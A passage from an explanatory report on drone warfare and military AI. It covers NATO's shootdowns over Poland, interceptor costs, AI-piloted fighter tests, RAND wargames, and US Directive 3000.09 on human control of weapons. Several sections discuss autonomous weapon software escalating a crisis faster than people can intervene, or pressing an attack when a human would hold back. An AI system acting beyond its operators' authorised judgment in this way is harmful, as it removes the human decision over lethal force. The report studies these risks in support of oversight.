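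Poland and its allies sent up F-16 and F-35 fighters and several types of helicopter, and put German Patriot missile batteries on alert, according to iNFOnews' *NATO’s first drone battle pits million-dollar jets against cheap drones, exposing vulnerabilities*. They shot down three or four drones. It was the first time NATO aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace.

In *Russian Drone Swarm Exposes NATO's Air Defense Gaps After Poland Incursion*, Litnarovych compares Poland's three kills out of 19 drones (16 percent) with Ukraine's reported 413 out of 458 (90 percent) in a similar raid. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ability, because Ukraine is at war and tries to destroy every drone it can, whereas NATO crews may have chosen to let some go.

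### A missile for a decoy

Dutch F-35s used Sidewinder missiles against the drones. Kohanets's *Dutch F-35s Down Russian $10K Drones in Poland* prices a Gerbera at about $10,000 and a Sidewinder at $2.8 million, a ratio of 280 to 1. The Libertarian Institute's *NATO Used F-35s and $450 Million Missiles to Down Russian Decoy Drones* reports that a Sidewinder could cost about $450,000 (the "million" in its headline is an error), which would make the ratio 45 to 1. The lower price is more plausible for the missile alone, because export prices often include spare parts and training.

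NATO can easily afford $450,000 missiles for four drones. But firing one at each of the 458 drones in the raid on Ukraine would cost $206 million in one night, and the stock of missiles would soon run out. A NATO official cited by the Libertarian Institute called using fighter jets against drones unsustainable.

DW (2025) quotes the opposing view that, to a commander facing an incursion, "the cost of the weapon doesn't matter at that moment in time". This is right in that, as with Patriots fired at Shaheds, the price of the missile should be weighed against the harm the drone could do:

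**shooting is worthwhile if: chance that the drone is armed × harm it would do > price of the missile + expected harm from the missile and debris**

Suppose an armed drone would do $10 million of damage, and missiles and debris cause an average of $50,000 of damage per shot. With a $450,000 missile, shooting is worthwhile if the drone is more than 5 percent likely to be armed. Attackers exploit this with decoys, because a defender who can't tell them from armed drones has to shoot at both.

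Shooting at drones can cause harm on the ground. A house in the village of Wyryki-Wola was wrecked that night. According to a photo caption in Litnarovych's article, drone debris caused the damage, but Graef and Oliker cite a report that Poland was investigating whether a missile from one of its own F-16s had destroyed a home.

Cheaper weapons would ease the problem. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) recommend guns and low-cost rockets. They also recommend several kinds of sensor, because many air defence radars were built to find fast, high-flying jets. Ukraine already tracks Shaheds by sound, with microphones on mobile phone towers. In November 2026, NATO opened a marketplace to help its members buy counter-drone equipment faster (NATO, 2026).

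### Did Russia mean to do it?

The foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion "deliberate and coordinated", according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, DW reported. Its ally Belarus said electronic warfare had sent the drones off course.

Some of the evidence supports Poland's view. Far more drones entered the country than Poland was used to, and an expert quoted by iNFOnews argued that, depending on how the drones navigated, they could have flown so deep into Poland only if Russia had given them a mission there. Graef and Oliker add that Russian diplomats reportedly told British, French and German officials days later that the incursion was a response to Ukrainian drone attacks inside Russia. If so, the diplomats contradicted Russia's denial.

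Other evidence points towards an accident. Belarus warned Poland that drones were coming, which would be odd if it was helping with a secret test. Jamming can also affect many drones at once. In 2026 several Ukrainian drones strayed into Finland and the Baltic states, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare. On balance the incursion was probably deliberate, but that is far from certain.

Its purpose is even less clear. In *Russia Tests NATO With Poland Drone Breach*, Fix and Dumbacher treat it as a test of the alliance. Graef and Oliker think Russia may have been more interested in persuading individual countries that supporting Ukraine would make them less safe. They expect this to fail because those countries believe a Russian victory would endanger them more.

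### From consultation to new rules

Poland invoked Article 4 of NATO's treaty, under which a member can call for consultations when it feels threatened. This is a much smaller step than invoking Article 5, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Poland also took the matter to the UN Security Council. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry, a mission to deter or intercept further incursions. NATO later described the mission as a bridge to more permanent defences.

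The largest change came at the Ankara summit in July 2026, when NATO agreed to turn its Baltic air policing mission into an air defence mission. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) reports that the mission's forces would gain authority to destroy objects that threaten Baltic airspace. Previously, governments had to approve each shot. According to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, NATO's top commander in Europe would now hold this authority and delegate it through an operations centre to the aircraft. Grosswald found no date for the change to take effect, and individual countries may still restrict what their own pilots do.

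These rules still leave the decision to fire to a human, but they move it from politicians to officers, who can act faster and have less opportunity to consider the diplomatic consequences.

NATO pilots had already begun shooting down drones more often. They destroyed stray Ukrainian drones over Estonia in May 2026 and over Latvia in June and August, according to The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026). Romanian jets shot down the one over Estonia, and French jets shot down one over Latvia, LRT (2026) reports. By October, Spanish F-18s were shooting down Russian drones over Romania, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days*.

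Some later incidents were more dangerous than the earlier one in Poland. In July 2026 a Russian cruise missile struck Polish territory, according to Prime Minister Donald Tusk, cited in Knox's *Russian missile struck Poland during large-scale attack on Ukraine* (2026). In September NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time, and bomb-disposal experts found explosives on it. It had been in Lithuanian airspace for about 30 minutes, according to ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). In November NATO jets twice failed to shoot down another drone there, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

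### Deniability

Ukraine kept Spider's Web secret until the drones took off, then claimed credit and published videos. It wanted Russia and its own allies to know who had done it.

In Poland, the wreckage made it hard for Russia to deny that the drones were Russian, but Russia could still deny sending them there on purpose. That denial was easier because there was no pilot to capture and question, and because a drone can plausibly go astray. But governments also deny incursions by crewed aircraft. Ten days later, three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and Russia denied that they had entered it.

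Deniability can also lead to false accusations. In autumn 2025 drone sightings disrupted several European airports, and many people blamed Russia. Later investigations found no clear link, and some of the objects were not drones, according to Graef and Oliker. A separate investigation into drones over military airfields found apparent connections to freighters with Russian crews. A government may hit the wrong country if it retaliates too soon, but waiting for proof may encourage more incursions.

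### Choosing a proportionate reply

Shooting down a decoy does little to deter the country that sent it. But if NATO had attacked the launch site, as Israel did in 2018, it would have been bombing Russia or Belarus in response to unarmed drones. The alliance chose intermediate measures: consultations, more patrols and, later, looser rules for opening fire.

Shooting down a crewed aircraft raises a different problem, because it may kill the pilot. Estonia's defence chief said that firing on the Russian fighters could have been a strategic mistake. Some commentators cited Turkey's 2015 shootdown of a Russian jet as proof that firing is safe. Graef and Oliker disagree, pointing out that Russian overflights continued and Turkey later softened its position.

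After Spider's Web, Russia had no comparable target to hit, because Ukraine has no strategic bombers. Russia was already attacking Ukrainian cities, so it could launch more such attacks or threaten something far worse.

A defender may also have very little time. If a drone flies at 25 metres a second, it can reach even a base 7 kilometres away in under five minutes. Three months before Spider's Web, the US Army's counter-drone office and RAND studied this problem in a wargame on defending American bases. RAND researcher Christopher Pernin described a drone flying towards the Pentagon, whose staff would have 67 seconds to find out whether the drone had permission to be there. Army Times reports that some US base commanders are allowed to use force against drones, while others could be prosecuted for it.

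### Repetition and the risk of war

Spider's Web would be hard to repeat because it depended on surprise, and Russia can now search trucks and shelter its aircraft. Incursions like the one in Poland can easily recur, and their repetition has changed NATO's response so that shooting down drones, which was unprecedented in September 2025, was almost routine a year later.

Russia doesn't seem to have retaliated for the drones NATO shot down. This is weak evidence that states show more restraint when the aircraft they lose have no crew, because Gerberas are cheap and expendable, and Russia could hardly retaliate for drones it denied sending.

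Neither operation led to direct war between Russia and NATO, but two cases are too few to show that such acts are safe. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of causing a war, there would still have been an 81 percent chance that neither did. Spider's Web is especially weak evidence because Russia and Ukraine were already at war and NATO was not the attacker. The Polish case is more relevant, but the drones were unarmed and apparently killed nobody. An armed drone that hit an apartment block might have brought a very different response.

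The two cases show that a state can destroy valuable aircraft deep inside another country without sending a crew, and that an incursion by cheap drones need not lead to war. They can't show how often such an incursion would lead to war. Even a very small risk per incursion adds up if incursions are frequent. Voxeurop describes an alert every two days on the Romanian border. If each alert had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a serious clash, the chance of at least one clash in a year would be about 17 percent.

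## Decisions at machine speed: AI pilots and a RAND wargame

After Iran shot down the American drone in 2019, Trump had hours to decide how to respond. Several researchers fear that autonomous forces would take this time away. If software on both sides can attack faster than people can judge what is happening, a crisis could turn into a war that nobody chose.

### What AI pilots have done

The best-known test of an AI pilot took place in September 2023 near Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA put machine-learning software in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, and flew it against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first real flights to pit AI against a human pilot in a dogfight, a fight at such close range that pilots can see each other. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With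 Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If the jets were closing on each other at that speed, they were little more than a second apart.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that human pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but never flipped the switch that would have given them control. This is good evidence that software can fly aggressively and close to another aircraft without a safety pilot having to step in. It is weaker evidence about any one version of the software because, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights.

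It is also unclear whether the software beat the human, because the Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop (2024) the result when DARPA announced the tests in April 2024. The tests focused on safety, and the Air Force wanted to use what it learned in the CCA programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. These were mock dogfights, so the software never had to decide whether to kill anyone.

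A Swedish test in 2025 came closer to a modern air battle. Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, let Centaur, an AI pilot from the German defence technology company Helsing, fly a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. The flights simulated combat beyond visual range, with a safety pilot on standby and a second Gripen as the enemy, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025). The Gripen E's own sensors found the target, while Centaur manoeuvred the jet and then prompted the pilot to fire simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

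Accounts of the last step differ. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that Centaur "issued fire commands", which could mean that the software made the decision. Saab (2025) says that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", which leaves the decision with the pilot. Saab's version is more likely to be exact because the company ran the flights. But the weapons were simulated, so the pilot risked nothing by following the cue, and the test can't show how carefully a pilot would consider one in a war.

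The CCA trials of 2026 added live missiles, but a human still ordered the first shot. Software has flown fighters at speeds and distances that leave no time for discussion, though none of these tests is known to have let it choose to fire a real weapon.

### How speed could start a war

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the fullest version of the argument that speed causes escalation. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots.

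Reacting first is an advantage in combat. A remote operator's command can take up to a few seconds to arrive, and a considered decision can take minutes. If an aircraft could be lost in that time, its commander has a reason to let software respond without waiting for a human. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that this might change if a rival was more willing to delegate. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the pace of war might eventually exceed what humans can manage, though perhaps only after several decades.

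Once both sides have delegated decisions to software, their programs react to each other. Each side can test its software against its own aircraft but not against the enemy's real software, so neither can know in advance how the two will interact. Altmann and Sauer give a civilian example from 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million.

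The same thing could happen with force. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two programs each answer the other's last move with 10 percent more force:

**force after n moves = starting force × 1.1ⁿ**

After 73 moves, the force is a thousand times its starting level. Leaders have three days to notice and intervene if each move takes an hour, but just over a minute if each takes a second. The rule of always answering with more force causes the spiral at either speed, but the speed determines whether anyone can stop it.

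An error could set off such an exchange. If two swarms of drones were close together in a crisis, their software would have a split second to react to signs of an attack, and might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. Warning systems made similar mistakes in the Cold War. In 1983 a Soviet system signalled incoming American missiles, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer point out that people had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and several hours for bombers.

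Software that fires back at once leaves no such pause. Stock markets create one artificially, with automatic "circuit breakers" that suspended trading in May 2010, when high-speed trading helped cause a sudden crash in New York. But no higher authority can suspend a battle between governments.

Escalation could also happen without a mistake. Swarms can attack from many directions at once and are hard to defend against, so the side that strikes first may gain a large advantage, and both sides know this. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO means only to drive out an invading army. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so its leaders might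 fear that they were about to lose those forces and use them first.

Laird also worries that if an enemy reduced its attacks to make room for negotiation, a program designed to exploit every opportunity might attack harder.

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, said in NTI's *Risky Business* that a country fighting at machine speed can win a war sooner but also lose it sooner. A government that feared losing within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as it received a warning.

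Real events support parts of this argument. The booksellers and the stock market show that interacting programs can run out of control, and the Cold War alarms show that warning systems fail and that people can catch the failure. But nobody seems to have observed two autonomous forces push a crisis into war. The fast contest between interceptors and jet-powered drones over Ukraine is a poor test, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that there isn't yet enough evidence to measure AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to escalate a crisis in this way only when both sides have them.

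### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND ran a wargame to explore what might happen, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons, and their forces included both crewed and uncrewed ships and aircraft. The players could set their weapons to different levels of autonomy.

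The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives the moves in order:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. This had little effect, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it.
2. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
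3. On the instructions of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans were baffled, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
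7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing more casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next if the game had continued. Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but that it was "a different game" after the first deaths.

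RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, which neither side intended. The moves listed above are better evidence for two other causes: people could not understand a machine's decision, as with the one-ship blockade, and attacking something without a crew seemed to carry little risk, so China did it twice. The sinking of the submarine, which changed the game most, came after the United States and Japan decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable. These moves may have included faster exchanges, but most of the turning points would have been dangerous even at a slower pace.

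RAND's analysis of the mix of people and machines is more useful. It separates who makes the decisions from who is physically present in the fighting:

| Decisions mainly by | Forces mainly | Expected escalation | Closest example in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Uncrewed | Less likely, and mistakes cost less | United States and Japan |
| Machines | Crewed | Very likely, and mistakes cost more | China |

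On this analysis, escalation becomes less likely when aircraft fly without crews, but more likely when machines decide whether to use force. Keeping humans in charge of that decision was safer, but by waiting for them to decide, the United States and Japan left China to choose when to escalate.

The players also changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. A weapon set to fire automatically is a threat because its owner has given up the chance to hold back at the last moment. The signal is only useful if the enemy notices and understands it, and China did not visibly react to the autonomous missile defences in the second move. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially when the other side is signalling that it wants to stop.

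It also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. The players in Lin-Greenberg's game who sent a crewed bomber to show "skin in the game" took a similar view. But allies might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker promise to defend them.

RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can reveal a route to war that nobody had considered, but it can't show how likely that route is. The AI was also created for the scenario, so its odd behaviour is weak evidence of how a real system would behave. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) adds that wargames give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. The seven moves of growing violence may partly reflect players' reluctance to spend a game waiting.

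### Other wargames

Published accounts of wargames and models with CCA-type aircraft mostly concern how many to buy and how to use them. Examples include the US Air Force games that favoured simpler aircraft for the CCA's second phase and Travis Sharp's model of a war over Taiwan. A study that starts with an invasion can't show whether the aircraft would have made the invasion more likely.

A tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, addressed escalation more directly. It assumed that both the United States and China would fill the Pacific with uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines, and examined how to prevent collisions and the clashes that might follow. Breaking Defense reports that the game's expert players favoured new safety rules even if China did not agree to them. CNAS (2024) recommends building on existing air and maritime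 safety rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an AI weapon set to fire automatically misfires. The main purpose was to compare the experts' choices with those of language models. Because the accident is written into the scenario, the game can show how people respond to it but not how often such accidents would happen.

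Another RAND experiment supports the first step of the speed argument, though it used ground vehicles. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial board game to simulate small battles between American and Russian forces. In the game, remotely operated vehicles were easier for an enemy to exploit than crewed or fully autonomous ones. If the same is true of aircraft, an air force that replaces crews with remote operators will be under pressure either to bring back the crews or to remove the operators too.

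### Fast flying and permission to fire

The simplest reply to the speed argument is that software can fly an aircraft at machine speed while a person decides whom to attack. In the Gripen tests, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and the pilot kept the decision to fire. An aircraft can also dodge a missile automatically without any risk of starting a war, and its software can leave the separate decision to fire back to a person.

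Human approval of each shot works better at long range than in a dogfight. At the closest point of the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, a human would have had about a second to approve a shot, which is too little time for judgment. But a pilot could approve the attack before the two aircraft met, much as a commander directing interceptor drones could.

Altmann and Sauer could answer that an air force may give up this division of labour once it starts losing aircraft. Horowitz doubts that governments would be so careless, at least with nuclear weapons. He argues that leaders want to keep control over escalation and that militaries want weapons that work, so they test them and are slow to trust them. He still sees a danger while a technology is new, when people expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. He also thinks a government is more likely to take risks with automation if it doubts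 that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The speed argument may therefore apply more to countries with small or vulnerable arsenals than to the United States.

### Limits set in advance

A commander can also make the slow decisions beforehand. The commander could confine an aircraft to one area for one hour, forbid it to attack anything with a crew, or require it to stop after two shots until a person renews its permission. Armed forces already accept automatic fire within tight limits. Altmann and Sauer note that some defensive weapons mounted on ships or trailers can shoot down incoming missiles and mortar shells without a human decision.

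Limits can act as the circuit breaker that international politics lacks. In the earlier example of two programs that each answer with 10 percent more force, suppose one side forbids its software to exceed double the starting level. That software reaches its limit after about eight moves. The other side's program then has nothing larger to answer, so it stops at 2.2 times the starting level. One side's limit can therefore end the spiral for both, which may help explain why the players in the CNAS game saw value in rules that China had not accepted.

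However, the side with the limit ends up with slightly less force than its opponent, and an opponent that wanted to win could exploit the limit. For this reason, Altmann and Sauer doubt that governments would agree to keep autonomous weapons away from one another or from nuclear targets. A limit also depends on the software recognising what it must not attack. To follow an order to spare crewed aircraft, for example, the software must be able to tell a CCA from the fighter beside it.

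### Buying time

Delegating a decision to software saves only the time that people would have spent on it. The weapon still has to reach its target:

**time from warning to impact = time the attacker takes to decide + travel time**

Suppose a human decision takes two minutes. If an aircraft then has to fly 500 kilometres at 250 metres a second, the attack takes about 35 minutes in total, and automating the decision shortens it by only 6 percent. If two swarms are 2 kilometres apart and closing at a combined 100 metres a second, automation cuts the total from 140 seconds to 20. The danger that Altmann and Sauer describe is therefore greatest when autonomous forces are already close together. Governments could reduce that danger by keeping the forces apart in a crisis, without agreeing on what the software may do.

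Uncrewed aircraft may also give leaders more time by making the first losses easier to bear. In 2019, Trump could call off a strike partly because no American had died. An uncrewed aircraft can also wait longer before firing, because no crew will die if it waits too long. This advantage depends on keeping a person in charge of the decision to fire.

Leaders might not use the extra time well. In RAND's game, China sank an uncrewed ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft, so both sides had a chance to stop before anyone died. Instead, the United States and Japan sank a crewed submarine.

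## Rules on human control in Washington and Geneva

Written rules partly determine whether a person keeps the decision to fire. The Pentagon has had a policy on this since 2012. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and governments have spent 13 years in Geneva discussing whether to write one. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons.

### Who selects the target

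The American policy is Directive 3000.09. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to armed aircraft with or without a crew. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** it attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous weapon system:** once somebody has activated it, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator.
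- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an attack.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with having a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find possible targets, rank them, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The Ukrainian software that draws a square around something its operator can barely see would count as semi-autonomous, provided the operator decides whether to attack.

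A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank or aircraft. A pilot who orders a CCA to attack one flight of four fighters can let its software pick which to shoot first, and the CCA remains semi-autonomous. If the pilot lets it attack any enemy fighter that enters an area, it is acting as an autonomous weapon.

Spider's Web falls close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Under the American definition, a drone that picked one bomber from a row its operator had selected would probably be semi-autonomous, while a drone ordered to look for any Tu-95 would be autonomous.

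The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire. It therefore seems not to cover an FPV drone that its operator steers through a fibre-optic cable until impact.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A weapon that shoots down missiles over the open sea may need less supervision than one that attacks vehicles in a town.

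The Pentagon directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding when to launch a weapon, where it may go and what it may attack, and then let it select the targets. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

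The directive does not require the military to keep a person in the loop when it uses autonomous functions, and much of it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. Pentagon officials have sometimes described it differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports one official's claim that, according to the directive, the military has always kept a person in the loop. That may describe what the armed forces do in practice. The Air Force's promise that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" is stricter than the directive, so the service could drop it without violating the directive if it obtained the necessary approvals.

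Other clauses in the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't request instructions, so it has to stop automatically. A weapon's controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do itself, and must let trained operators switch functions on and off. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a cautious commander and a reckless one can set very different limits.

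### How much testing is enough

The armed forces must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If engineers change the weapon after its first operational tests, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work.

The directive lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and human error among the causes of failure. But it defines "minimizing" failure narrowly, as reducing unintended attacks and their harm to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This definition does not cover failures that waste money without causing an unintended attack, such as the quarter of Jajcay's drones that could not take off.

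The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. A rule of thumb from statistics shows how much testing a given figure would require, for 95 percent confidence:

**number of trials without an error = 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate**

To show that a drone attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If each trial destroyed a drone, this would cost $1.5 million with $500 FPV drones and $105 million with $35,000 LUCAS drones, although testers could avoid much of the expense by stopping each attack before impact. Cheap drones are therefore easier to test thoroughly than expensive aircraft. But the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and testers would have to start again after a significant change to the software.

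### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

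Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and has had a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown this, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from those the officials approved. An ordinary weapon also needs a review if it is made autonomous. A software update that let a CCA attack without human permission would therefore need both rounds of approval.

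Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, from sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

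The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. An automatic system that protected a CCA from an incoming missile would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a system that fired back at a crewed fighter would qualify, because the directive does not specify whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment.

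The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The law of war, the general testing rules and the requirement for appropriate human judgment still apply. But the waiver removes the outside check on whether a weapon meets those requirements, probably when commanders most want the weapon. The clause sets no limit on how long a waiver can last.

The procedure may have discouraged autonomous weapons more than intended. Lawfare reports that, before the 2023 revision, some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing them. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

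### Three aircraft under the directive

| | American category | Human's position | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman whose pilot approves each shot | Semi-autonomous | In the loop | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Drone that follows a human-chosen target after losing its link | Semi-autonomous | In the loop for the choice, but unable to call off the attack | No |
| Drone that picks targets within an area | Autonomous | On the loop if an operator can stop it, otherwise out of it | Yes, twice, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

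The wingman is the simplest case, but its category depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which seem able to carry out a whole attack by themselves. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. If the Pentagon intends to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision, it can treat the drone as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review.

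The directive also clearly allows a drone to continue towards a target that a person has selected. This is harder to apply when the target changes before the drone arrives. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm against a tank formation spotted by aircraft 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or how they could identify which tanks belonged to the original formation.

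Ships raise the same problem over longer distances. A weapon that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it as likely as possible that its sensor will see only the target they selected. How likely that is depends on how far the ship could have gone:

**area to search = π × (ship's speed × time since the last sighting)²**

During a LUCAS drone's five-hour flight, a 20-knot warship could move anywhere within an area of 31,400 square nautical miles, all of which the drone might have to search. An updated position half an hour before the drone arrives would shrink that area to 314 square nautical miles. If there were one other ship in every 1,000 square nautical miles, the drone would have to tell its target from about 31 others without the update, and probably from none with it. An operator selects the warship in both cases, but without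 the update the software makes much of the choice.

American policy allows a drone to pick its own targets within an area if officials approve the weapon. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive weapon of this kind, and knows of no report that it has used one. That interpretation is doubtful because the directive provides a way to authorise such weapons and does not require the Pentagon to announce approvals. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as an autonomous weapon that reportedly selects its own targets.

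### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete an update and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the rest of the memorandum, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for reliable, controllable AI.

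These aims can conflict, and the memorandum leaves the Pentagon to decide how to balance them. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so under a strict reading it would be uncontrollable for the last part of its flight. The Pentagon would more likely accept a design that keeps the drone within limits set beforehand.

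Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

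Gallego's point about allies is strong, because an army can replace a cheap drone in days but may take years to replace an air base. But the objection depends on what the new text contains, and an update could also tighten the rules. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should pass a law to keep humans central to decisions about using force.

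No revised directive seems to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without releasing it, although it published the 2023 version. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some new guidance on military AI will probably stay secret.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The deadlines Vincent lists cover matters such as the choice of a commander and new career fields for robotics, but not the directive.

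### Congress and the dispute with Anthropic

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own proposal on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text as largely endorsing autonomous weapons while stressing human responsibility. It would turn the existing senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. It would also require autonomous weapons to have:

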